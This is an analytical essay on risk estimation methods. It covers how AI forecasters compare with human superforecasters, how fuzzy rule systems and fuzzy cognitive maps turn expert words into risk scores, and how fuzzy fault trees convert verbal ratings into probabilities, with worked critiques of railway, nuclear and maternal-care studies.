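A better test is to ask models about real events that happen after their training. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) over many questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about level with the best humans on ordinary questions. The strongest evidence comes from Metaculus, where both answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 AI systems lost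 by 12 points, so adding forecasters did not help when many of them were worse.

ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. In July 2026, several systems were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, though Good Judgment is not a neutral party. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that on questions taken from prediction markets, no entrant had reliably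 beaten the market price it was given, and neither had the superforecasters.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good Brier score does not guarantee good calibration. Suppose a forecaster rates every event at 1 or 99 percent, and 5 percent of the forecasts at each level are wrong. The Brier score is an excellent 0.049, but events rated at 1 percent happen five times as often as stated. Changing the ratings to 5 and 95 percent would fix the calibration but improve the score by less than 0.002. The score is even less sensitive for rarer events. Rating a one-in-1,000 risk as one in 100 adds less than 0.0001 to the expected score but multiplies the estimate of expected harm by ten.

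Calibration was a particular weakness of models a year ago. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several on 300 prediction-market questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, close to the 0.15 to 0.20 that superforecasters typically get on similar questions, but the superforecasters were much better calibrated. Newer models have since caught up with superforecasters on overall accuracy. Developers can correct a model's probabilities by fitting a curve to its past forecasts and their outcomes, which improved Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no Metaculus questions. But this correction requires known outcomes, which are often unavailable for the values in a risk model.

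Risk models also rely on conditional forecasts. SaferAI's panel, for example, estimates what would happen if attackers had an AI system with certain abilities. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. In the nearest test with known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. On one benchmark, the largest miss came when the hidden system was better than all the others, which is the case that matters most for a new danger. The panels' ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

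These weaknesses are harder to spot when the estimator always gives a number. A human expert can decline a question or say that it lies outside their field. SaferAI's instructions require an estimate and a range from every persona for every value, so a guess about state espionage has the same form as a well-informed estimate about phishing emails. The simulation then processes both in the same way, and for rare disasters there will probably be no outcomes to check the guess against. Analysts could reduce the problem by allowing "no basis for an estimate" as an answer and sending those questions to people.

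### Drawing the causal links

In SaferAI's method, people still decide which stages an attack has, although a language model ranks some of the benchmark tasks by difficulty. A model could also draw the causal structure itself. One format for this is the fuzzy cognitive map, a network of causes in which each link has a strength from −1 to 1. A positive link means that one factor increases another, and a negative link means that it reduces it. Each factor has a level from 0 to 1, which a program updates in steps:

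$$x_j^{\text{new}} = f(w_{1j}x_1 + w_{2j}x_2 + \cdots + w_{nj}x_n)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the current levels of the factors, $w_{1j}$ to $w_{nj}$ are the strengths of their links to factor $j$, and $f$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose smoking is at 1 and blood pressure at 0.6, and their links to stroke risk are 0.4 and 0.7. The total is 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82, which a common choice of $f$ converts to 0.69. This is a level of activity in the map, not a 69 percent chance of a stroke. Because the links can form loops, the program repeats the step until the levels settle or start to cycle.

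Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, propose combining maps from human or artificial experts by averaging the link strengths. If a factor is missing from an expert's map, they enter its links as zero. If one expert gives a factor's link a strength of 0.8 and another never thought of that factor, an equal mixture gives 0.4, as if the second expert had said that the factor had no effect.

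They then adjust the weights for each question, giving more to experts whose maps would change the combined prediction. The idea comes from the law of evidence, where a fact is relevant only if it makes a disputed claim more or less likely. In their example, the share of the expert who started with half the total weight fell to between 8 and 13 percent. This method protects unusual views, which the ransom panel failed to do, but it can also give more weight to a map that stands out because it is wrong.

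The seven "experts" in the test were altered copies of one map of stroke risk with 13 factors. A program had randomly removed some links, reversed others and added noise. The test shows how the method combines conflicting maps, but it cannot show whether doctors or language models draw links that match what happens to patients.

### When to use a model panel

The practical case for model panels is strong. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study with human experts takes three to four months, and they mention an American assessment of five nuclear plants that took several hundred experts and multiple years. SaferAI's nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, and few people know both AI and cybercrime well. Analysts can also question a model panel again whenever the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz did this with a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, adding observations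 made after 2018, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28 percent. They do not claim that a fall of that size was right. The new observations differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres per ice sheet, less than their margins of error.

Murray and colleagues argue that models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because analysts could then afford many more estimates. This is a good argument for covering more scenarios, but a weaker one for trusting any single estimate, since repeated answers from the same model add little new information. For now, model panels seem most useful for preparing a human elicitation. They can reveal ambiguous questions cheaply, as they did with the ransom. Analysts can also use first-round disagreement between different developers' models, before any summary has made the estimates converge, to identify which estimates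 most need the few human experts available.

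## How fuzzy rules turn words into a risk score

In elicitation, an expert gives a probability or a quantity. Many engineers would find it easier to say that a pipe is dangerous if it is highly corroded and has gone a long time without inspection. Fuzzy rules let a program calculate with statements like this. Experts write the rules and define the words in them, such as "highly corroded". The program then works out how well a particular pipe fits each rule and combines the rules' conclusions into one number.

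### Turning measurements into words

A membership function converts a measurement into a membership degree, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the measurement fits a word. Suppose an engineer sets the degree for "highly corroded" at 0 for a pipe that has lost 20 percent or less of its wall thickness and at 1 for a pipe that has lost 60 percent or more, with the degree rising in a straight line in between. A pipe that has lost half its wall then has a degree of (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. If the degree for a "long" inspection gap rises in the same way from 0 at 2 years to 1 at 12 years, a gap of 8 years has a degree of 0.6. Treating "low" corrosion and a "short" gap as the opposites means subtracting these degrees from 1, which gives 0.25 and 0.4.

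Most risk systems use trapezoids or triangles. A trapezoid has four corners, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$:

$$\mu(x) = \begin{cases} (x-a)/(b-a) & a \le x \le b \\ 1 & b \le x \le c \\ (d-x)/(d-c) & c \le x \le d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A triangle is a trapezoid with $b = c$, so only one value fits the word perfectly. The trapezoid for the pipe's "highly corroded" has no right-hand slope, because the degree stays at 1 to the end of the scale.

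The 0.75 describes how well the corrosion measurement fits the word. It is not a probability, and it can be 0.75 even if the engineer has measured the corrosion exactly. Degrees also need not add up to 1. *Applying Fuzzy Logic to Risk Assessment and Decision-Making* (Shang and Hossen, 2013) gives the example of a credit score that is "high" to degree 0.6, "average" to degree 0.22 and "low" to degree 0.

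In *Risk Assessment Applications of Fuzzy Logic*, Shapiro and Koissi (2015) also say there are "no hard rules" for drawing these functions. They list several approaches, including an expert's intuition, polls and pairwise comparisons.

### Rule strength and the Takagi-Sugeno design

Suppose the engineer writes four rules, each ending in a yearly probability of a leak. The first is "if the pipe is highly corroded and the inspection gap is long, the probability is 0.08". To apply it, the program needs a single number for how well the pipe meets both conditions. This is the rule's strength, and there are two common ways to calculate it:

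$$\text{AND:}\quad \min(\mu_A, \mu_B) \quad \text{or} \quad \mu_A \times \mu_B$$

For OR, the matching choices are the larger of the two degrees or their sum minus their product. A rule that applied if the pipe was highly corroded or the gap was long would have a strength of 0.75 under the first choice and 0.9 under the second.

| Corrosion | Inspection gap | Rule's conclusion | Strength (product) | Strength (minimum) |
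|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| High | Short | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Low | Long | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Low | Short | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In a Takagi-Sugeno system, each rule ends in a number, and the output is the average of those numbers weighted by rule strength:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, y_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the strength of rule $k$ and $y_k$ its conclusion. If the strengths are calculated with products, they add up to 1, and the output is 0.036 + 0.009 + 0.003 + 0.0005 = 0.0485. If they are calculated with minimums, they add up to 1.5 and the weighted sum is 0.06625, so the output is about 0.044. The conclusions in this example are fixed numbers. *Fuzzy Neural Network Performance and Interpretability of Quantum Wavefunction Probability Predictions* (Zanineli, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the more general form, in which each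 conclusion is a formula that depends on the measurements, such as $y_k = b_k + a_k x$.

The minimum gives a lower estimate because weak rules count for more. The rule for a pipe in good condition gets 17 percent of the total weight instead of 10. Nothing about the pipe or the engineer's knowledge determines which calculation the engineer's "and" should mean. The two estimates differ by only about 10 percent, but an operator that digs up every pipe rated above 0.045 would dig up this one under one calculation and not the other.

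### The Mamdani design

In a Mamdani system, a rule's conclusion is also expressed in words, such as "the risk is high". The design dates from the 1970s, when engineers wanted to automate industrial processes by copying their operators' rules of thumb. Shapiro and Koissi found that insurance papers mention this type most often.

The program first calculates the strength of each rule, normally with the minimum. It then cuts the top off each conclusion's membership function at that height, lays the remaining shapes over one another and keeps the outline:

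$$\mu_{\text{out}}(y) = \max_k \, \min\big(w_k,\ \mu_{B_k}(y)\big)$$

where $\mu_{B_k}$ is the membership function of rule $k$'s conclusion. The result is a shape, so the program still has to reduce it to one ordinary number, a step called defuzzification. The usual method is to find the shape's centre of gravity:

$$y^* = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, \mu_{\text{out}}(y_j)}{\sum_j \mu_{\text{out}}(y_j)}$$

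with the sums running over closely spaced points on the output scale.

For the pipe, suppose risk runs from 0 to 10. "Low" falls from degree 1 at 0 to degree 0 at 5, "medium" is a triangle that peaks at 5 and reaches 0 at both ends, and "high" rises from degree 0 at 5 to degree 1 at 10. The four rules now give "high", "medium", "medium" and "low". The program cuts off "high" at 0.6, "medium" at 0.4 (the stronger of its two rules) and "low" at 0.25. The centre of gravity of the combined shape is about 5.7.

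Other defuzzification methods can give very different scores. *Mamdani Fuzzy Systems for Modelling and Simulation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2018) describes one that takes the left end of the highest part of the outline and another that takes the right end. For the same pipe and rules, these would give 8 and 10.

Taking the centre of gravity also keeps scores away from the ends of the scale. A pipe that fully met both conditions of the most dangerous rule would score only 8.3, and the safest possible pipe would score 1.7. Someone who assumed that the worst pipes score 10 would underestimate the risk of a pipe that scored 8.3.

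Izquierdo and Izquierdo mainly object that the output does not follow logically from the rules. They consider the single rule "if X is large, then Y is large", where both run from 0 to 10 and a value of 7 is large to degree 0.7. Y should then be at least as large as X, but when X is 10, the centre of gravity puts Y at about 6.7. When X is 1, Y is still about 5.2. They accept that Mamdani systems work well for controlling machinery. An engineer there can see within minutes that a setting is wrong and adjust the rules, but a risk score for a rare accident does not get that kind of correction.

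### Shunting at Hammersmith depot

In *A fuzzy reasoning and fuzzy-analytical hierarchy process based approach*, An, Chen and Baker (2011) built a Mamdani system for assessing railway risks. They tried it on shunting, the moving of trains within a depot, at Hammersmith on the London Underground. They considered 17 outcomes in seven groups, such as derailments, electrocutions and falls.

Each outcome has three inputs. The frequency of the initial failure has seven grades, from "remote" (less than once in 175 years) to "common" (every 4 to 20 days). The probability that the failure leads to the outcome also has seven grades, and severity has five. Severity is measured in fatality equivalents, with 10 major injuries or 200 minor ones counting as one death. There are 245 rules (7 × 7 × 5), one for each combination, based on expert judgement. Each rule assigns a risk level of "low", "possible",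 "substantial" or "high", on a scale from 0 to 10.

The input figures came from historical records, so the experts' judgement entered through the rules and a set of weights. Five experts compared the seven groups in pairs, judging which was more important and by how much. Each expert's vote counted for between 0.16 and 0.24 of the total, with more for longer experience. The system turned these comparisons into weights for the groups and used them to average the groups' scores. The depot as a whole scored 3.29, which is rated "possible", meaning that the risk is tolerable but worth reducing further if that is cost-effective.

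An average is a strange way to combine risks. The typical electrocution outcome scored 6.00, or "substantial", but readers can't tell that from the overall score. Because the weights add up to 1, discovering an eighth group of hazards with a score of 1 would lower the depot's score, even though the depot would be more dangerous than anyone had thought.

The individual scores also have problems. The table compares some of these scores with the expected harm, the product of the three inputs.

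| Outcome | Failures per year | Probability of outcome | Severity | Expected harm per year | Fuzzy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocution, typical | 0.0571 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.027 | 6.00 |
| Slip or trip, fatal | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.00625 | 3.00 |
| Train fire, typical | 0.015 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.000075 | 3.00 |
| Collision hazard, worst case | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.00015 | 0.82 |
| Slip or trip, major injury | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.00375 | 0.80 |

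Fatal slips and typical train fires got the same score, though the expected harm from the slips is 83 times greater. Seven of the 17 outcomes scored exactly 3.00. The shape for "possible" is symmetrical around 3, so if every rule that applies gives "possible", the centre of gravity is 3 however strong the rules are.

The last two rows are harder to defend. A slip causing major injury is worse than the collision on two inputs and equal on the third, yet its score is lower. This follows from the published membership functions. The collision's frequency lies between two grades, so its strongest rule has a strength of only 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the slip. Both outcomes trigger only rules whose output is "low". The shape for "low" slopes on its right side, so the slip's stronger rule, which cuts the shape higher up, moves the centre of gravity to the left and lowers the score. The difference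 of 0.02 would not change any decision at Hammersmith, but a ranking based on these scores would put the two outcomes in the wrong order.

An and colleagues compared their scores with those from equivalent fatality analysis, a conventional method that multiplies frequency by severity. Both methods scored typical electrocutions highest, but their rankings agreed less below that. The typical outcome of the collision hazard had the second-highest fuzzy score, but only one outcome scored lower on the conventional method. An and colleagues say their method gives more reliable results, but they did not test either set of scores against later accidents, so the comparison cannot show which method was right where the two disagreed.

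Fuzzy risk scores are common in risk assessment. Tay's *On Fuzzy inference system based Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA) methodology* (2009) lists examples for nuclear plant water systems, engines, semiconductor production and a fishing vessel, and notes that researchers had paid little attention to whether such scores were valid.

### Where the rules go wrong

Full coverage needs a rule for every combination of grades, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five inputs with five grades each need 5⁵ = 3,125 rules, and a sixth such input raises that to 15,625. An expert who spent one minute on each of the 3,125 rules would need 52 hours. Jee, Tay and Lim (2015), in *A new two-stage fuzzy inference system-based approach to prioritize failures*, consider it impractical to collect all the rules from users. *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (2018) attributes this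 "rule explosion" to the fact that each input triggers all the rules that cover it.

The usual remedy, described in MathWorks' *FIS Trees*, is to connect several small sets of rules in a tree. One set might combine corrosion and inspection gap into "pipe condition", which another set combines with pressure. With two inputs per set, five inputs need four sets of 25 rules, or 100 in total. But the expert must now write rules about intermediate quantities that nobody measures. Later rules also treat two pipes with the same "condition" score alike, even if high pressure is much more dangerous for one of them.

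If experts skip some of the rules instead, the effect can be hard to notice. Without its first rule, the pipe system would still return an answer from the remaining three. With products, its estimate would fall from 0.0485 to about 0.023, because the missing rule covered the most dangerous pipes. The omission would be obvious only for a pipe that was fully "highly corroded" with a fully "long" gap, because no rule would apply and the program would have to divide zero by zero. Izquierdo and Izquierdo mention that designers sometimes supply a default output for such cases. A low default would make the worst pipes look safe.

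Contradictions can be just as hard to notice. If a second expert added a rule that highly corroded pipes with long gaps have a leak probability of 0.02, the program would average it with the first expert's 0.08 and return 0.040. The user would not learn that the two experts disagreed by a factor of four about the pipes that matter most. Kerk, Tay and Lim (2019) treat inconsistent and incomplete rules as practical problems that designers should expect, along with rules that lower the risk score as a danger increases.

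Putting the rules in the right order does not fully prevent that last fault, as the Hammersmith scores suggest. *Only smooth rule bases can generate monotone Mamdani-Assilian models* shows that the mathematical operators and the shapes of the output words matter too. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) describes a more recent example, a fuzzy component attached to a language model. It gives each grade a bell-shaped membership function and could choose the grade with the highest degree of membership. But a wide bell can rise above a narrower one again far from both centres, so a higher input can lead to a lower grade. The researchers found one such reversal when they tested a million input values. For the final output, they switched to choosing the grade with the nearest centre and proved that this grade never falls as the input rises. Designers of other systems can at least run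 the same kind of test by raising each input in small steps and checking whether the score ever falls.

How people understand a word can affect the result more than any of these technical choices. Shang and Hossen point out that two mortgage assessors may agree that applicants with a "high" credit score deserve a good rate, but define "high" differently. Suppose another engineer agrees with all four pipe rules but thinks that "highly corroded" should start to apply at 30 percent of the wall and apply fully only at 80 percent. The same pipe is then highly corroded to degree 0.4, and the estimate with products falls from 0.0485 to 0.032. The two engineers could approve the same list of rules without discovering that they define "highly corroded" differently.

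### Checking the rules formally

A program can find some of these faults. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) does this with a fuzzy Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and conclusions, and bars stand for the rules connecting them. The program starts from a set of facts and traces which conclusions the rules can reach. It checks for gaps (conditions that no other rule can establish, or conclusions that lead nowhere), contradictions, loops and redundant rules.

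Dyoub and Lisi use the example of a care robot whose patient refuses to take a medicine. The rules use the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to rate the risk of physical harm as low, medium or high. The robot then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. They split the rules into 12 simple ones and found none of the four kinds of error.

They then compared the rules with a reference model they had discussed with experts in the field. The rules had left out an input (the long-term consequences of missing the medicine) and a rule that depended on it. The structural check could not have found this, because rules can be complete for the inputs they have and still leave out something important.

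After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi ran two test cases. Their method calculates the degree of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the degree of its weakest condition by the rule's certainty factor. In the first case, "high risk" needed a degree above 0.70 and got min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72. In the second, the robot's decision to try again later also needed a degree above 0.70 but got only 0.64. Their formula would also multiply this by the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8, giving 0.51, so the system fails the test either way.

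A structural check is still worth running on a system with hundreds of rules, where a person could overlook a contradiction. But it would not have caught the reversed scores at Hammersmith, because they came from the membership functions and the defuzzification, which a Petri net of the rules leaves out. The comparison with a reference model covers more than structure, but it tests only whether the rules agree with the experts who helped to shape the reference. Testing whether those experts were right about the risk would require records of what happened to patients who refused their medicine.

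## How a fuzzy score is turned into a probability

The risk scores at Hammersmith depot ran from 0 to 10 and had no unit. An engineer cannot put such a score into a fault tree, because its AND and OR gates combine probabilities. When experts have rated some basic events only in words, the engineer can use a fuzzy fault tree, which first converts each rating into a probability.

### From a word to a number

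*Framework, Approach and System of Intelligent Fault Tree Analysis* (Purba, 2013), a thesis on nuclear safety, uses the example of a valve that supplies cooling water from a storage tank. Three imaginary experts each choose one of five terms for how likely the valve is to fail. Two choose "low" and one chooses "very low".

Each term stands for a fuzzy number, which represents a vague quantity as a range of values, each with a membership degree. "Low" is a triangle that starts at 0.1, peaks at 0.25 and ends at 0.4. "Very low" starts at 0, peaks at 0.1 and ends at 0.2. The analyst averages the corners of the three experts' triangles to get a triangle with corners at about 0.07, 0.20 and 0.33. Defuzzifying this triangle by its centre of gravity gives a possibility score of 0.2.

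That 0.2 is not a 20 percent chance of failure. It only shows where the experts' words fall on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a probability, analysts commonly use a formula from the Japanese engineer Takehisa Onisawa:

$$p = 10^{-K}, \qquad K = 2.301 \times \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $s$ is the possibility score and $p$ is the probability. A score of 0 gets a probability of 0. For the valve, $(0.8/0.2)^{1/3}$ is 1.587, so $K$ is 3.65 and the probability is 0.00022, or about 1 in 4,500. The analyst enters that figure in the tree, and the gate calculations use it in the same way as a figure from a maintenance log.

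The formula converts the scores into a very wide range of probabilities. A score of 0.1 becomes a probability of about 1 in 61,000, a score of 0.3 about 1 in 1,100, and a score of 0.9 about 1 in 13.

### Where the 2.301 comes from

The number 2.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 200. At a score of 0.5, the fraction in the formula equals 1, so the probability is 1 in 200, whether the experts were rating a valve, a pressure sensor or a midwife.

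Onisawa's early work aimed to include human and environmental causes of failure in reliability analysis. *An Approach to Failure Analysis Using Fuzzy Unreliability* (Onisawa and Sugeno, 1985) replaced the failure rates in a fault tree with a fuzzy "likelihood of failure". *Performance Shaping Factors modelling using human error possibility and Fuzzy integrals* (Onisawa, 1986) built an "error possibility" from a human error rate and its upper and lower bounds, and tested the model in four types of experiment on a microcomputer. Users of the conversion formula usually cite Onisawa's *An approach to human reliability in man-machine systems using error possibility* (1988).

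According to Purba, the constant comes from the lower bound on the human error rate, a few in 100,000, and the error rate for routine tasks, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Together these give the benchmark of 1 in 200. The logarithm reflects the idea that human sensation is proportional to the logarithm of a physical quantity. This is a reason to use a logarithmic scale, but it does not explain why the midpoint for a machine should be a human error rate.

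Onisawa (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Fuzzy Reliability Analysis*, extended the idea to machines by using a failure possibility for technical components alongside the error possibility for their operators. In that work, the possibility came from a failure rate, adjusted for conditions such as the environment and the operator's stress. But analysts now use the formula in the opposite direction, because they have the experts' words but no failure rate. The constant then has to supply information that would otherwise come from records.

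The constant is easier to defend in a hospital, where many of the events are human errors, although calling a resuscitation team in time is not a routine task. For reactor equipment it looks far too high. Purba lists 15 failures in the systems that shut down Babcock & Wilcox reactors in the United States, with probabilities estimated from operating experience between 1984 and 1998. They range from about 4 in 100 million to 6 in 10,000, so even the highest is only about an eighth of 1 in 200. Purba also notes that a probability of 1 in 1,000 could count as high for a nuclear accident and low for a motorcycle accident. An analyst who uses the same constant for hospitals and reactors therefore has to redefine words such as "high" and "low" or change the defuzzification rule.

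### One cooling system, three answers

The choice of defuzzification rule can matter as much as the constant. *A Hybrid Approach for Fault Tree Analysis*, by Purba, Lu and colleagues, analyses an emergency cooling system that supplies water when a reactor loses its coolant, using a fault tree with 19 basic events. For illustration, it assigns some events a probability of 0.00015, as if from failure records, and describes each of the others with either a trapezoidal fuzzy number with corners at 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.3 or a triangular one with corners at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3.

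To defuzzify a shape, they found its centre of gravity, with horizontal position $x_0$ and height $y_0$, and measured its distance from the origin:

$$s = \sqrt{x_0^2 + y_0^2}$$

For the trapezoid, $x_0$ is 0.2 and $y_0$ is 0.444, so the score is 0.487 and the probability is 0.00457. The usual centre-of-gravity rule does not use the height, so it gives a score of 0.2 and a probability of 0.00022. The choice of rule therefore changes the probability twentyfold for the same rating.

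The height of a shape's centre is one-third for every triangle and between one-third and one-half for a trapezoid, regardless of how likely the failure is. Under the distance rule, the score therefore cannot fall below one-third, and the probability cannot fall below 0.00126, or about 1 in 800, however unlikely the experts think the failure is. At the other end of the scale, a triangle with corners at 0.92, 0.96 and 1, which Purba later used for "very high", gets a score above 1, which the formula turns into an impossible probability of 3.8.

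The thesis introduced another rule, based on part of the area under the shape. For a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$, it simplifies to:

$$s = \frac{4a + b + c}{18}$$

This score cannot exceed one-third, so a triangular rating gets a probability of at most 0.00126, which was the lowest it could get under the distance rule. The two rules therefore never agree on a triangular rating.

The table compares the three rules. The top row contains Purba and colleagues' published results for the cooling system, and the other two rows are new calculations from the same ratings. The first three columns of figures cover the 13 events that can each disable the system alone, according to their importance table. The other six events matter only in combination and add very little.

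| Defuzzification rule | Each of 3 triangle events | Each of 3 trapezoid events | Each of 7 events with a given probability | Cooling system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from origin | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 0.00015 | 0.0214 |
| Centre of gravity | 0.00029 | 0.00022 | 0.00015 | 0.0026 |
| Rule from the 2013 thesis | 0.0000009 | 0.0000016 | 0.00015 | 0.0011 |

Switching from the distance rule to the centre of gravity cuts the calculated probability of losing cooling about eightfold and changes the practical advice. Purba and colleagues concluded that the three trapezoid events were the most critical, followed by the three triangle events, and that the plant should redesign or change these six components. With the centre of gravity, the triangle events are the most critical. With the 2013 rule, the seven events with given probabilities account for more than 99 percent of the risk, so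 redesigning the other six components would barely reduce it. Purba developed the 2013 rule for a different set of fuzzy numbers, so the last row is not a fair test of it. But an analyst could not determine from the original ratings which rule to use.

The published total is also questionable because the paper's list of failure combinations joins two pairs of these 13 events with AND gates, while its importance table counts all four events separately. If the list is right, the total under the distance rule should be about 0.012 instead of 0.021.

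### Testing the conversion on reactor records

Purba compared the results of five defuzzification rules with the records for the 15 reactor failures. In one of these failures, at least half the control rods fail to drop into the reactor. The estimated probability of this is 0.000000041. The centre of gravity rule gave a figure about 630 times too high, and the distance rule about 37,000 times too high. The new rule gave 0.000000031, and it came closest to the records for all 15 failures.

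This evidence is weaker than it looks because Purba made up the experts' ratings. According to the thesis, the ratings in a later test with 37 failures were meant to give the closest match to the known values. Both tests show that some choice of words can reproduce the records under the new rule, but not that engineers without records would choose those words.

The conversion did not always match the thesis's own definitions or recorded failure data. The thesis defines "moderate" as a probability between 1 and 10 in a million, but the new rule converts the triangle for "moderate" to 64 in a million. If an expert followed the definition, the rule would overstate the risk at least sixfold. At the top of the scale, the rule understates the risk. One type of calculator that helps to trigger a shutdown had a recorded failure probability of 0.0076. All seven imaginary experts rated its failure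 "very high", but the conversion gave only 0.001.

### Thirty-six errors in maternal care

Feiz-Arefi, Laal and colleagues (2026) used the same formula with the centre of gravity in *Analyzing human factors affecting severe maternal morbidity (SMM) using fuzzy Bayesian network*, a hospital study of serious harm to women's health from pregnancy and childbirth. They reviewed ten years of case files from two Iranian universities and built a fault tree with 36 basic events, such as failing to follow up a high-risk mother or calling a resuscitation team too late.

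Eighteen experts rated the events on a five-point verbal scale because there were no data on how often each error occurred. Senior experts' ratings carried more weight, so a surgeon's counted for nearly twice as much as a midwife's. The converted ratings gave each event a probability between 0.00023 and 0.00074. The overall probability of severe harm, calculated with the fault tree, was 0.0196.

They also entered the ratings in a Bayesian network, which links events through tables of conditional probabilities. The network gave a probability of 0.0193 without common causes and 0.0167 with them. The agreement between the first two figures doesn't independently support either, because both were calculated from the same ratings.

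The fault tree's total probability depends heavily on how many events the researchers included. Every intermediate event in the tree has a probability above 0.00075. An AND gate joining even the two most likely intermediate events would give only about 0.00007, so all the gates must be OR gates. With probabilities this small, an OR gate's output is nearly the sum of its inputs. The total of 0.0196 is therefore an average of about 0.00054 for each of the 36 events. The total would be about 0.008 if all 36 had the lowest published probability, and about 0.026 if they all had the highest.

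Dividing an event into smaller ones should not change the total probability. If the chance of failing to control bleeding is 0.0007, the chances of failing to give a drug and failing to operate must add up to 0.0007. Verbal ratings do not have to add up. An expert could reasonably rate both the whole event and each of its parts "low", and the formula would then give each part the same probability as the whole. If the researchers had split every event in two and the experts had rated both halves like the original, the total would have risen from 0.0196 to about 0.039 with no change in the care women received.

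The published list includes "failure to control bleeding" twice, each time with a probability of 0.00073. The two entries may refer to different stages of care, but the descriptions are identical and both add to the total.

The drop to 0.0167 is also hard to interpret. Overlap between causes can lower an OR gate's probability, because some failures happen together, but never below the probability of its most likely input. The probability of one intermediate event, "lack of risk control", fell from 0.00127 to 0.00006, even though no basic event had a probability below 0.00023. The inputs must therefore have changed, most likely because the network replaced some of the original ratings with much smaller conditional probabilities, such as 0.0000237. Feiz-Arefi and colleagues suggest that the type of gate and the way they filled in the tables could explain the lower total.

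They did not compare any of the three totals with the observed rate of severe harm at the two universities. They also do not say whether 0.0196 is the risk per birth, per admission or per year, so anyone else would find the comparison difficult to make.

### Do the rankings survive?

Defenders of fuzzy fault trees can reply that the order of the causes matters more than the absolute numbers. A hospital deciding what to fix first may not need the exact probability of each error. Purba writes that the ranking of basic events is more important than their importance scores, and Feiz-Arefi and colleagues use their results mainly to recommend better control of bleeding and better teamwork.

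Some researchers use the numbers less cautiously. In *Quantitative risk estimation of CNG station by using fuzzy bayesian networks*, Abbasi Kharajou, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) applied Onisawa's formula to a natural gas filling station, with another defuzzification rule. They entered the resulting accident frequency in software that estimates the risk to people nearby. That estimate depends on the size of the frequency, so a twentyfold error could decide whether the station looks safe enough to have homes next to it.

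In some fault trees, the choice of rule does not affect the ranking. The five rules in Purba's comparison gave values that differed by a factor of up to 48,000, but the same ranking of the 15 reactor failures. All the ratings were triangles whose centres have the same height, so a rating further up the scale got a higher score under every rule.

The thesis also includes a fault tree for a complete reactor shutdown system, in which the simultaneous failure of several relays contributes most to the risk. Recalculating the tree's main failure combinations with the centre of gravity instead of the new rule raises the total probability about 180-fold. The relay failure remains the largest contributor, but its share of the risk falls from 85 percent to about two-thirds.

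The cooling system's ranking changed because its fault tree mixed triangular with trapezoidal fuzzy numbers, and fuzzy ratings with given probabilities. Changing Onisawa's constant would have a more limited effect. It multiplies every $K$ by the same factor, so the fuzzy events stay in the same order, as do combinations made up only of fuzzy events. But they all move up or down relative to events with recorded failure rates. An analyst could therefore make a pump whose failure rate comes from maintenance records look like the plant's biggest problem, or a minor one, by changing a constant unrelated to the pump.

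In the maternal study, the ranking of errors changed when common causes were included, even though the ratings and the defuzzification rule stayed the same. Feiz-Arefi and colleagues list the six most critical errors with and without common causes, and only three appear on both lists: poor coordination between departments during resuscitation, failure to check for bleeding, and one of the two entries for failure to control it. Calling the resuscitation team too late ranked first without common causes but is missing from the other list. The top probabilities were already close. Values of 0.00074 and 0.00073 correspond to possibility scores about 0.001 apart, a much smaller difference than a five-point verbal scale can reliably measure.

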